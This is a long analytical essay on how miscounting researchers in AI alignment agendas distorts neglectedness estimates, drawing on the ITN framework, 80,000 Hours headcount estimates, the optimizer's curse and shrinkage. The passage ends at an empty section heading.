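# How errors in counting alignment researchers change estimates of neglectedness

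## How a count of researchers becomes an estimate of neglectedness

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The field consists of several dozen lines of work, some with thousands of papers and some with only a handful of people. Researchers choosing a project and donors deciding what to fund often want to know how neglected each line of work is. The usual estimate is one divided by the number of people working on it, so when that number is small, a small counting error changes the estimate a lot. If a count misses three of the six people in a line of work, that line looks twice as neglected as it is.

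Neglectedness in this sense comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the movement's EA Forum, traces the idea to Holden Karnofsky, who began comparing causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) around 2013. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, turned the three criteria into a formula in late 2014.

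### Agendas, FTEs and headcounts

An agenda is a line of alignment research with shared aims or methods, usually spread over several papers and groups. This is close to the definition in *Methodology*, the notes behind Shallow Review, an annual survey that sorted a year of technical AI safety work into about 70 agendas. The survey's editors call the relation between agendas, papers and organisations messy and many-to-many. One lab can contribute to several agendas, and one person can appear under more than one. Agendas range from tightly organised ones, like the Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic, to enormous ones with no leader.

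Since people split their time, a list of names overstates the effort. Research statisticians get round this with the full-time equivalent, or FTE, which DZHW's *Terms A-Z*, a research institute's glossary, defines as a unit for expressing part-time research work as full-time work. Two half-time researchers make one FTE. An agenda's headcount, N, is the estimated number of FTEs working on it. (Official statistics use the word differently. Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, publishes research staff both in FTEs and in "head count", meaning persons, so five people who each work two days a week are a head count of five and 2 FTEs.)

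The gap between names and FTEs can be large. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* listed four names under a small theoretical agenda called Altair agent foundations and estimated its size at 1 to 10 FTEs. In reply, the agenda's lead added a fifth name and put the size at 2 FTEs, averaged over the year.

People care about N because of diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem take the easiest opportunities, and those who come later have to work harder for the same progress. In the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) gave the example that the first book on superintelligence matters much more than the 101st. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact work, recommends estimating how many resources a problem already gets in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of its career guide. The chapter applies the same questions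 to projects within a single area. Newcomers to alignment have to choose between such projects, and one purpose of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is to help new researchers orient themselves and know their options.

### The three-factor formula

Cotton-Barratt's version defines each factor as a ratio:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
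- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person

Multiply the three together and the percentages cancel. What remains is good done per extra person, the marginal value of joining the agenda.

Neglectedness is the easiest of the three to calculate. If N people work on an agenda and one more joins, effort rises by 100/N percent. One more person therefore raises effort by 25% when four people already work on the agenda, and by 1% when a hundred do. Neglectedness is proportional to 1/N, since the factor of 100 cancels when agendas are compared.

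Importance and neglectedness have to refer to the same problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that defining the problem differently for each will distort the result. Suppose someone splits an agenda of ten people into two agendas of five, so that each half looks twice as neglected. If each half is also assigned half the importance, the ratio of importance to N stays the same. If each half is assigned the importance of the whole, the estimated marginal value of joining doubles, even though only the labels have changed.

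The three factors multiply to marginal value whatever number is used for N, because the percentage increase in resources cancels. The essay *Against neglectedness* objects to the formula partly on this ground. An error in N distorts the answer only if tractability stays the same when N changes, which depends on the shape of the returns. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder compare two cases in *The Significance Persistence Contingency Framework*. Let W be the work done and X the progress made. If returns are linear, so that X = W, then tractability as the formula defines it equals W and exactly cancels the 1/W, so every worker contributes the same amount however many there are. If returns are logarithmic, so that X = a·log W, then tractability is the constant a and marginal progress is a/W, which does depend on how much work has been done.

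### Logarithmic returns

Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort produces the same gain. Write S for importance and T for tractability, and let the value produced by N people be

V = S·T·ln N

Going from N people to 2N adds S·T·ln 2, whatever N was. So the step from 2 people to 4 is worth as much as the step from 200 to 400, but two newcomers produce the gain in the small agenda and two hundred produce it in the large one. Each newcomer to the small agenda is worth a hundred times as much. Differentiating gives the same result in general:

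dV/dN = S·T/N

This is the three-factor formula again, with 1/N as neglectedness. Strictly, the derivative describes a very small addition of effort. A whole extra person adds S·T·ln(1 + 1/N). When N is 2, that is 0.41·S·T, while the 1/N approximation gives 0.50·S·T. When N is 300, the two differ by less than 0.2%. The approximation therefore slightly overstates what an extra person adds to the smallest agendas, but this error is small compared with the counting errors discussed below.

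In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt derives the logarithmic relationship between work and benefit from a simple model of a research field. The field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude. There are about as many problems at each order of magnitude, and a problem's difficulty is unrelated to how much good its solution does. Researchers who start with the easiest problems need about ten times as much work to clear each successive order of magnitude but get about the same benefit each time, so total benefit grows logarithmically with work.

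Cotton-Barratt also modelled researchers who don't know which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. With 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, raising total work from 200 units to 1,000 should cut the marginal return to a fifth under logarithmic returns. In the model it fell to about a quarter, which is close enough for most purposes. But Cotton-Barratt adds that the approximation can break down near the beginning of a field, which is where a very small agenda is likely to be.

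Funders also use the logarithm, though not always. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the large funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled returns at the charity evaluator GiveWell with a curve on which marginal value is inversely proportional to resources raised to the power 0.375. The choice of curve changes how much a miscount affects the estimate. If half the people in an agenda go uncounted, its apparent marginal value rises by 100% under the logarithmic curve, but by only about 30% under the GiveWell curve.

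N could also count either current researchers or all the work done so far. 80,000 Hours notes that for a problem that needs solving only once, such as developing a vaccine, what matters is all the resources spent over the history of the research. Most alignment agendas look more like developing a vaccine than like delivering mosquito nets every year. If one agenda has had two people for ten years and another has had ten people for one year, the first is five times as neglected by current headcount but half as neglected by accumulated work (20 person-years against 10). Published surveys mostly give current FTEs, so people divide by those.

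### What a miscount does to 1/N

A relative error is an error as a fraction of the true value. For small errors, the relative error in 1/N is about the same size as the relative error in N, with the opposite sign. If the count is 1% too low, the estimate of neglectedness is about 1% too high. Missing three people can therefore be trivial or serious, depending on how many researchers there are.

| People at work | People counted | True neglectedness | Apparent neglectedness | Apparent ÷ true |
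|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| 10 | 7 | 10.0% | 14.3% | 1.43 |
| 30 | 27 | 3.33% | 3.70% | 1.11 |
| 303 | 300 | 0.330% | 0.333% | 1.01 |

The rule of thumb fails for large errors, where an undercount changes the estimate more than an overcount of the same size. If an agenda has six researchers, counting three too few doubles its estimated neglectedness, while counting three too many lowers it by a third. If the count misses all six, the estimate is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Misclassification, or assigning a researcher to the wrong agenda, undercounts one agenda and overcounts another.

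The same lopsidedness appears when someone reports a count with a margin. Suppose an agenda has 4 FTEs, give or take 2. The central estimate of neglectedness is 1/4. If the true number is 6, neglectedness is 1/6, which is 33% lower than the central estimate. If it is 2, neglectedness is 1/2, which is 100% higher. This also biases the average upward. If 2, 4 and 6 are equally likely, the average neglectedness is 0.306, which is 22% higher than 1/4, even though the average headcount is 4.

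### Errors as factors

The error in a count of researchers is easier to work with as a factor than as a number of people. If the count is four, give or take a factor of two, the true number is between 2 and 8. Neglectedness, calculated as one divided by the count, is then between 1/8 and 1/2, which is also a factor of two either way from 1/4. A margin in people doesn't carry over unchanged like this. A factor also can't produce a negative headcount, whereas "three, give or take four" does.

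People who compile counts already tend to treat errors as factors. Shallow Review says that because it uses only public information, it is off by "some additional unknown factor". The range of 1 to 10 FTEs for Altair agent foundations spans a factor of ten. Its natural midpoint is the geometric one, about 3.2, which is within a factor of 1.6 of the lead's figure of 2. The ordinary midpoint of 5.5 is off by a factor of 2.75.

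To calculate with such ranges, one has to say how likely each is to contain the true value. A 90% interval is a range that someone judges 90% likely to contain it. If such judgements are sound, the true value will fall outside about one in ten of these intervals.

The matching distribution is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the bell curve. It suits quantities that are uncertain by a factor, because the true number is as likely to be below half the median as above double it. The log spread, σ, is the standard deviation of ln N. For a median m, the 90% interval runs from m·e^(−1.645σ) to m·e^(1.645σ). An interval from 2 to 8 around a median of 4 gives σ = 0.42, and reading the 1-to-10 range as a 90% interval gives σ = 0.70. Because ln(1/N) = −ln N, neglectedness is also lognormal, with the same σ as the headcount.

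That algebra is enough for one agenda. Comparing dozens is harder, particularly when a researcher missing from one agenda's count may have been counted under another, and the usual tool is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a headcount for each agenda at random from that agenda's probability distribution, calculates neglectedness, ranks the agendas, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the answer is. If an agenda ranks first in 40% of the draws, it has a 40% chance of being the most neglected, assuming the input distributions are right.

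### Neglectedness as a score

80,000 Hours also compares problems by ratio, scoring each criterion on a logarithmic scale where two points represent a factor of ten. A problem with one full-time worker or fewer scores 12 for neglectedness, one with 10 scores 10, and one with 100 scores 8. Interpolating between these steps gives a score of 12 − 2·log₁₀N for N workers. A threefold error in N therefore changes the score by 2·log₁₀3, or about 0.95 points, whether the true number is 5 or 5,000.

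That is a modest shift on this scale. When 80,000 Hours compares the total scores of two problems, it treats a difference of 3 points or less as a close call and is reasonably confident only when the difference is at least 4. Three points correspond to a factor of about 32, so an agenda with three people and one with ninety would be a close call if they differed in nothing else. The scale was built to compare world problems such as global health and factory farming, whose budgets differ more than a thousandfold, and most alignment agendas would score close together on it.

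The scale is even coarser for the smallest fields. 80,000 Hours is reluctant to give very high neglectedness scores because it thinks even obscure problems usually attract some group it may not have heard of. Unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise, it assumes that a problem receives at least $1 million a year, which caps the score at 10. Under that rule, agendas with two people and eight people would get the same score.

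## The view that rough counts are good enough

Someone who compares problems on a scale as coarse as 80,000 Hours's might conclude that careful counting isn't worth the trouble. Benjamin Hilton argued something like this in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (January 2023).

Hilton estimated that about 400 FTEs were working directly on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The 90% interval ran from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of the 400 worked on technical safety and the rest on strategy, governance and advocacy.

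### How Hilton reached 400

Hilton's estimate counts researchers, engineers and other staff who work directly on technical AI safety or on AI strategy and governance. It leaves out people still training for such work and engineers who build systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use them. It also excludes work on other harms from AI, even where that work might reduce existential risk indirectly.

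Hilton then estimated the number in three ways. First, he went through the organisations in AI Watch, a database of people and groups in the field, and estimated each one's FTEs from its listed staff and researchers. Second, he adapted an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech that included a share of academic computer science, and added an allowance for other academic fields. Third, he took Stephen McAleese's 2022 figures and made minor changes to the classification of organisations.

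| Starting point | Technical safety: mean FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy: mean FTEs (90% interval) | Sum of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 347 |
| Leech | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 680 |
| McAleese | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 348 |

Hilton combined the three with a geometric mean:

(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

(151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

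The sum is 419, which rounds to the published 400, and 74% of it is technical. Ordinary averages would have given 458, because the high figure of 580 raises an ordinary average more. That 9% difference is small compared with the threefold gap between the lowest and highest technical estimates.

Hilton also estimated that around 800 people, not counted in the 400, were in complementary roles such as support staff, with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357.

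### Why he stopped after two days

Hilton spent about two days on the estimate and guessed that more work wouldn't improve it by "decision-relevant amounts". An earlier version had taken three or four hours and come out at 300. The change from 300 to 400 is proportionally large, but the field is highly neglected at either number. The underlying data also had large errors that were hard to reduce with more effort, and a longer study would still have depended on judgement about what counts as working directly on the problem. Hilton hoped that mistakes in the calculation and in judging individual organisations would roughly cancel, as people usually hope in a Fermi estimate (a quick calculation from rough guesses).

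The point about 300 and 400 is well supported. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a count of 300 people gives a neglectedness score of 7.0, and 400 gives 6.8. Even across the whole 90% interval, from 200 to 1,000 people, the score varies by only 1.4 points.

Later estimates have moved much further, but the verdict has not changed. 80,000 Hours has replaced the article that carried Hilton's estimate with a new profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. In it, Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) give the 2022 figure as about 300. They cite a 2025 analysis that found 1,100 people, which they think might be an undercount because it covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. They estimate that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, not all of them focused on power-seeking AI. They still call the work neglected, and point out that a single environmental organisation,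 the Nature Conservancy, has around 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

The estimate has risen perhaps tenfold since 2022, partly because the field grew and partly because the definition widened. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the neglectedness score falls to about 5. A field with a million people would score 0 on the same formula, and 80,000 Hours' current career guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, refers to millions of people working on climate change or global health. The gap on neglectedness alone is therefore at least five points, which would be enough for a confident comparison if the problems differed in nothing else.

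Others accept similarly rough figures. When a reader asked how many people work on these risks, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that thousands rather than tens of thousands work on misalignment, judging from the organisations Todd knew. 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster but had not published them. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) used a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies to argue that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Even if they needed three flights, the imbalance between that work and the money going into more powerful systems would still be large.

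### Gaps too large for a miscount to reverse

The same reasoning applies to agendas when they differ enough in size. The 2025 Shallow Review puts iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs, at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", because the post-training teams at most labs work on it. It puts natural abstractions, a theoretical agenda about how people and AI systems form concepts, at 1 to 10, so iterative alignment is at least fifty times as large. One more person adds at least 10% to the effort on natural abstractions and less than 0.2% to the effort on iterative alignment.

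The two counts would have to be off by a combined factor of more than 50 to reverse that order. For example, iterative alignment would need to have fewer than 70 people instead of 500, and natural abstractions more than 70 instead of 10. I can't think of a plausible way to miscount that badly in both directions.

 

The phrase "in some sense" matters because many people on post-training teams may not think of themselves as alignment researchers. But even if only one in ten of the 500 belongs in the count, iterative alignment still has 50 people, five times the top of the range for natural abstractions.

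A fivefold gap is a useful threshold for ranking two agendas by headcount. If each headcount is lognormal with σ = 0.70, the log spread of a 1-to-10 range read as a 90% interval, and the errors in the two counts are independent, the logarithm of their ratio has a spread of 0.70 × √2, or 0.99. The agenda with the higher median is then about 95% likely to be the larger one if the medians differ fivefold, but only 76% likely if they differ twofold.

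A comparison in the career guide easily passes this test. 80,000 Hours estimates that probably around 1,000 people are researching AI alignment and control, and that tens of people are working directly on preventing people from using AI to concentrate power. A note cites Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) for the larger figure, which lists about 600 FTEs in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The better number for alignment and control is arguably 600, but power concentration is far more neglected whichever figure is used.

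### Which errors cancel

Hilton's hope that errors cancel is reasonable for a total that is the sum of many separate counts. Suppose a field has n organisations of equal size, and the count for each is typically off by 50%, independently of the others. Some counts are too high and others too low, so the error in the total grows with √n while the total grows with n, and the relative error is 50%/√n. With 67 organisations, the number of active technical ones in McAleese's dataset, that is about 6%.

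Real organisations aren't equal in size. Those in the dataset range from 1 FTE to 50, and a 50% error at a large organisation matters more. If organisation i has size sᵢ, the formula becomes

relative error in the total = 50% × √(Σsᵢ²) / Σsᵢ

With McAleese's sizes the answer is 9%, the same as for about 31 equal organisations. That is still quite accurate for a whole field. Within a single category, there are fewer organisations and less cancels:

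| Category | Active organisations | FTEs | Error in the category's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 22% |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 34% |
| AI control | 2 | 11 | 46% |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 1 | 4 | 50% |

The headcount for AI control has a larger percentage error than the one for agent foundations, even though AI control has more people, because one organisation, Redwood Research, accounts for 10 of its 11 FTEs. The headcount for an agenda with a single organisation keeps the full 50% error.

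These figures also assume that the errors are independent. An error that pushes every organisation's count in the same direction doesn't shrink as the number of organisations grows. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors at any two of the 67 equal organisations raises the typical error in the total from 6% to 17%.

Many of the errors in these counts are probably shared across organisations. The same definition of "working directly" is applied to every organisation, and including complementary roles would have tripled Hilton's total. A commenter on Hilton's post objected that such a count excludes many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from the work it includes. A commenter on McAleese's analysis noticed that revisions to the figures for past years were consistently upward, which one would not expect if errors cancelled. McAleese replied that the new dataset included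 more organisations, and that a change in how the model treats an organisation's early years had also raised the older figures.

Hilton's published interval of 200 to 1,000 is about as wide as it would be if the three methods shared their errors. Assuming that each method's estimate is lognormal and that the errors for technical safety and governance are independent of each other, the 90% interval for the total would be roughly 190 to 1,030 if errors were shared across methods, and roughly 260 to 700 if they were independent across methods. On that reading, using three methods instead of one did little to narrow the uncertainty.

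Errors that affect every agenda do less harm when the aim is to compare agendas. If a count misses half the people in each agenda, it doubles every estimate of neglectedness but does not change the ranking. But a definition of who counts as an alignment researcher rarely affects all agendas equally. A rule that counts only people at self-described AI safety organisations will miss more people in an agenda pursued by university groups than in one pursued by a few dedicated nonprofits.

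Hilton's estimates based on AI Watch and on McAleese's figures give almost the same total, 347 and 348, but governance makes up 44% of the first and 23% of the second. Technical safety has 1.3 times as many people as governance in the AI Watch estimate, and 5.8 times as many in Hilton's third estimate, which is based on Leech. Governance is the smaller field in all three, so a rough count can establish that, but not how much more neglected it is.

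For the smallest agendas, a rough count may not even show which has fewer researchers. The Shallow Review gives natural abstractions the same range, 1 to 10 FTEs, as tiling agents, an agenda about how an AI system could modify itself without becoming unaligned. With so few people in each, errors have little chance to cancel. If a count finds three people on one agenda and four on another, the two are actually equal if it missed one researcher on the first. Hilton's argument for stopping early addressed a different question, whether the field as a whole was highly neglected, and the answer to that was the same for 300 people as for 400.

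## The view that small counts cannot support a ranking

Finding the most neglected agenda means comparing the smallest ones, where counting errors have little chance to cancel. Statisticians argue against trusting such comparisons in general, because small groups have the largest relative errors. Chance therefore moves them furthest in a ranking, and the top entry tends to be one whose score came out too high. A low count makes an agenda look more neglected, so the agenda ranked most neglected is likely to be one where the count missed people.

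This argument comes from work on counties, schools, hospitals and business decisions. Nobody seems to have published it for alignment agendas, so applying it to them here is an extrapolation. The agendas in the worked examples below are invented.

### Why small groups fill the extremes

The argument rests on the same square-root rule that makes independent errors cancel in a large total, which Abraham de Moivre published in 1730. Under this rule, an average of 4 observations is five times as variable as an average of 100. In *The Most Dangerous Equation*, Wainer (2007) collected cases in which people who didn't know the rule drew false and sometimes expensive conclusions.

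Kidney cancer rates in US counties are one example. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are mostly rural, lie in the Midwest, South and West, and are often next to each other, so clean air and fresh food are unlikely to explain the low rates. Both groups have small populations. A county of 100 people with no kidney cancer deaths falls in the lowest group, and a single death would put it among the highest. Rates in the small counties ran from 0 to 20 per 100,000, while the large counties were all close to 5.

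Wainer and Harris Zwerling also looked at fifth-grade reading scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the top 50 schools were among the smallest 3%, about four times as many as expected if size made no difference. Evidence of this kind encouraged the Gates Foundation and other funders to spend what Wainer estimates was more than a billion dollars on splitting large schools into small ones. But nine of the bottom 50 schools were also in that smallest 3%. Size had almost no overall relation to fifth-grade scores, and in eleventh grade the larger schools did better. In 2005 the foundation announced that it was moving away from converting large schools.

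The square root also governs counts of researchers. Suppose a survey finds each person on an agenda with probability p, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the count, as a fraction of its average, is

√((1 − p)/(pN))

With p = 0.8, that is 22% for an agenda of 5 people and 5% for an agenda of 100.

The parallel with counties isn't complete, though. A county's population may be unrelated to its true cancer rate, so chance can put a small county at either end of the list. But neglectedness is a measure of an agenda's size, so an agenda of five people belongs near the top of the list, and chance won't move it to the bottom among agendas with hundreds. Chance mostly affects the order among the small agendas, which is the order that matters to someone choosing the most neglected one.

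### How uncertain a rank can be

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter studied league tables, the published rankings of schools, hospitals and surgeons. For some of these, they used Monte Carlo simulation to calculate rank intervals, the ranges of ranks that each institution could plausibly hold given the uncertainty in the data. A 95% interval, for example, covers 95% of the ranks that the institution received across the simulated draws.

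In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) examined the ranking of 15 Scottish health boards by teenage conception rate. The Western Isles had the lowest rate, based on only six conceptions. At most, they could conclude that the Western Isles belonged in the lowest quarter, two other boards in the lower half and four in the upper half. The other eight could have been in either half.

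Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also looked at 17 New York heart surgeons, ranked by death rates after bypass operations and adjusted for how ill the patients were. Each surgeon had done more than 200 operations, but each rate was based on only 5 to 33 deaths. They could confidently place just five of the 17 surgeons in the top or bottom half of the table. Other researchers had found that 46% of the surgeons moved from one half to the other in a single year, and blamed the method of adjusting for illness. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought this much movement was inevitable when ranking people of broadly similar ability.

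If the 1-to-10 ranges that Shallow Review publishes for small agendas are 90% intervals, those headcounts are noisier than a count of five deaths, even though the researchers on an agenda could all be found in principle and the number of patients who die depends heavily on chance. The ranges would have a log spread of 0.70, while chance alone gives a count of five deaths a log spread of about 0.45.

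Larger samples help less than one might hope. In a 1996 paper, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used exam results from 325 schools and colleges, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades, and estimated that about two thirds of all possible pairs of institutions could not be separated. The paper still accepts rankings as a way to pick out institutions at the extremes for further study, as long as nobody treats them as final judgments. According to the magazine Public Finance, Goldstein and George Leckie later called for school league tables to be scrapped because only a handful of schools could be identified as better or worse than average.

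### Ten equally neglected agendas

Counting errors can produce a false ranking even when all the agendas are equally neglected. In one example, ten agendas each have five researchers and a true neglectedness of 20%, and a survey finds each researcher independently with probability 0.8.

| Researchers found | Probability for one agenda | Apparent neglectedness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 20% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 25% |
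| 3 | 20.5% | 33% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 50% |
| 0 or 1 | 0.7% | 100% or undefined |

Each agenda has a 26% chance of being counted as having three researchers or fewer, so the chance that at least one of the ten is counted that low is 1 − 0.737¹⁰, or about 95%. The chance of a count of two or fewer is 5.8% for a single agenda and about 45% for at least one of the ten. The top-ranked agenda therefore almost always looks at least 1.7 times as neglected as it is, and nearly half the time at least 2.5 times.

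Part of this error comes from the survey missing a fifth of all researchers. Dividing every count by 0.8 corrects the average count to 5, the true value. But a count of 2 only becomes 2.5, so that agenda still looks twice as neglected as it is.

The distortion is much smaller for larger agendas. If the ten agendas had 100 people each, the average count would be 80 and the lowest would typically be about 74, so the top-ranked agenda would look about 8% more neglected than the average count implies. With five people each, the average count would be 4 and the lowest would average 2.5, so the top-ranked agenda would look about 60% more neglected.

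### The winner's curse

The example uses equal agendas and a particular kind of error, but the effect requires neither. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. The winner's curse is a closely related effect in bidding. The firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid is likely to have underestimated its costs.

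Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the option picked for having the highest estimate with the option that is truly best.

- The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, or it would not have come top.
- The pick's true value is no higher than the best option's true value.
- Subtracting, the amount by which the pick is overestimated is at least the amount by which the best option is overestimated.
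- The best option's estimate is unbiased, so its overestimate averages zero. The pick's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

The average is above zero whenever errors sometimes put a worse option on top.

In Smith and Winkler's examples, which Ben-Haim reproduces, the options have equal true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The top estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average with three options and by 1.54 with ten. A textbook passage that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2 for thirty options. If the errors in the logarithms of headcounts have σ = 0.70, the top-ranked of three equally neglected agendas would typically look 1.8 times as neglected as it really is. The factor would be 2.9 with ten agendas and about 4 with thirty.

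Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their original figure contained a simulation error, and the uncorrected numbers still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes. When three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54 and not 0.22, according to Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. At two standard deviations it is 0.21 and not 0.05. With σ = 0.70, a gap of one standard deviation between agendas is roughly a factor of two in headcount, so the corrected figures translate as follows:

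| True headcounts | Chance that the smallest agenda comes top | Typical overstatement of the top agenda's neglectedness |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | all equal | 1.8 times |
| 5, 10, 20 | 73% | 1.5 times |
| 5, 20, 80 | 92% | 1.2 times |
| 5, 40, 320 | 98% | 1.05 times |

This view is consistent with the case for rough counts when the gaps between counts are wide. If three agendas have 5, 40 and 320 people, both the ranking and the estimate for the top-ranked agenda are reliable.

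Even where the gaps are narrow, the winner's curse doesn't mean that picking the top agenda is a mistake. As Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*, the decision can be sound even if the estimate of what it will achieve is too optimistic. With headcounts of 5, 10 and 20, the agenda with the lowest count is still the best bet, though it won't be as neglected as it looks.

That defence fails when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator ranking 30 interventions. The true effects all came from the same distribution, but the errors in the estimates were spread four times as widely for half of the interventions. One of these noisier interventions ranked first in 93% of runs and was usually the wrong choice. The evaluator would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the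 noisier interventions and choosing the one with the highest estimate from the rest.

Small agendas resemble the noisy interventions in titotal's simulation because their counts have the largest relative errors. But the noisy interventions were no better on average than the others, whereas small agendas are more neglected than large ones. The result applies more directly to agendas of similar size whose researchers are not equally easy to count. For example, if the researchers on one agenda publish under a single organisation's name and those on another are scattered across universities, the second count is noisier, so the second agenda is more likely to be ranked most neglected by mistake.

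The winner's curse also depends on whether the errors are shared. Smith and Winkler considered two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the decision maker will choose an overestimated option. If both errors always go the same way, the chance is 50% and the choice is not overestimated on average. A survey that misses the same share of every agenda's researchers therefore produces little winner's curse. Misclassification makes the curse worse, because it removes a researcher from one agenda's count and adds them to another's.

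### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler propose a remedy they call "disciplined skepticism". Before ranking the options, the decision maker combines each estimate with a prior expectation, which is what they would have guessed without the estimate. This method, called shrinkage, moves estimates toward the typical value and adjusts noisier estimates more. Wainer mentions a version known as Kelley's equation, in which the best estimate of a true value lies between the observed value and its group's average.

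For headcounts, the natural scale is again logarithmic. Let σ be the log spread of the counting error and τ the log spread of true headcounts across agendas. Then

ln(adjusted headcount) = w·ln(count) + (1 − w)·ln(typical headcount)

w = 1/(1 + (σ/τ)²)

The weight w depends only on the spread of counting errors relative to the spread of real differences between agendas. If the errors are relatively small, w is close to 1 and the adjusted count is close to the original. If they are relatively large, w is close to 0 and the adjusted count is close to the typical count.

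Suppose a survey finds 3 people on an agenda, with σ = 0.7, and that a typical agenda has 20 people, with τ = 1.0. The weight on the count is 1/1.49, or 0.67, and

ln(adjusted headcount) = 0.67 × 1.10 + 0.33 × 3.00 ≈ 1.72

which gives a headcount of about 5.6. The estimate of neglectedness falls from 33% to 18%.

The estimate of 5.6 is uncertain. It is the median of a lognormal distribution with a log spread of 0.57, so the 90% interval runs from about 2.2 to 14. Because 1/N is convex, the average neglectedness over that distribution is 21%, slightly above the 18% given by 1/5.6. The average is the right figure for calculating the expected value of joining the agenda, but both are well below 33%.

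If all the agendas have the same σ and the same typical headcount, shrinkage moves every count by the same rule, so it corrects the estimate for the top agenda without changing the order. The order can change when some counts are more reliable than others. Suppose another agenda has a count of 4 that its lead has checked, so that σ is only 0.2. Its adjusted headcount is 4.3, and it now ranks as more neglected than the agenda with a count of 3.

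Adjusting the estimates works well in titotal's simulation, where the spreads are known. The reliable estimates get a weight of 0.8 and the noisy ones a weight of 0.2. Picking the highest estimate was right about 30% of the time before the adjustment and about 75% of the time after it.

### What to shrink toward

Outside a simulation, someone has to decide what counts as a typical agenda. A reader of Muehlhauser's post objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from.

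The difficulty is easy to see with a small theoretical agenda like natural abstractions. One could compare it with all the agendas in Shallow Review, which include iterative alignment with its 500 or more people, or only with other theoretical agendas, many of which have a handful. Here is what happens to the same count of 3, with σ = 0.7, under different choices:

| Typical headcount | Log spread across agendas (τ) | Weight on the count | Adjusted headcount |
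|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 10.5 |

The adjusted headcount varies threefold, which is as large as many of the counting errors that shrinkage is meant to correct. A critic could fairly say the analyst has replaced a data error with a judgement about categories.

The spreads are hard to estimate as well. As titotal notes, nobody observes the true values, only estimates that mix real differences with errors. If the errors are independent of the true headcounts, the squares of the two log spreads add up to the square of the observed log spread. An observed log spread of 1.22 across published counts fits σ = 0.7 and τ = 1.0, σ = 0.5 and τ = 1.11, or σ = 0.9 and τ = 0.82 equally well. With a typical headcount of 20, a count of 3 is adjusted to 4.1 if σ = 0.5 and to 8.4 if σ = 0.9.

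GiveWell has faced the same problem with charities. According to titotal, it does not explicitly correct for the winner's curse, partly because of these difficulties, and believes that its close scrutiny of each charity already reduces the effect. But it does discount some individual results heavily. For deworming, where the evidence that treatment raises income comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment, it multiplies the estimate by 0.13.

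I don't think the objection justifies using the raw count. Doing so sets τ to infinity, which assumes that, before anyone looked, an agenda was as likely to have around 3,000 people as around 3. That is also a choice of comparison group, and a much less plausible one than any in the table. The corrected headcount is higher than the raw count in every row, as it would be under any choice if the typical agenda has more than 3 people. The direction of the correction is therefore fairly secure, but its size depends on judgement.

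### What shrinkage hides

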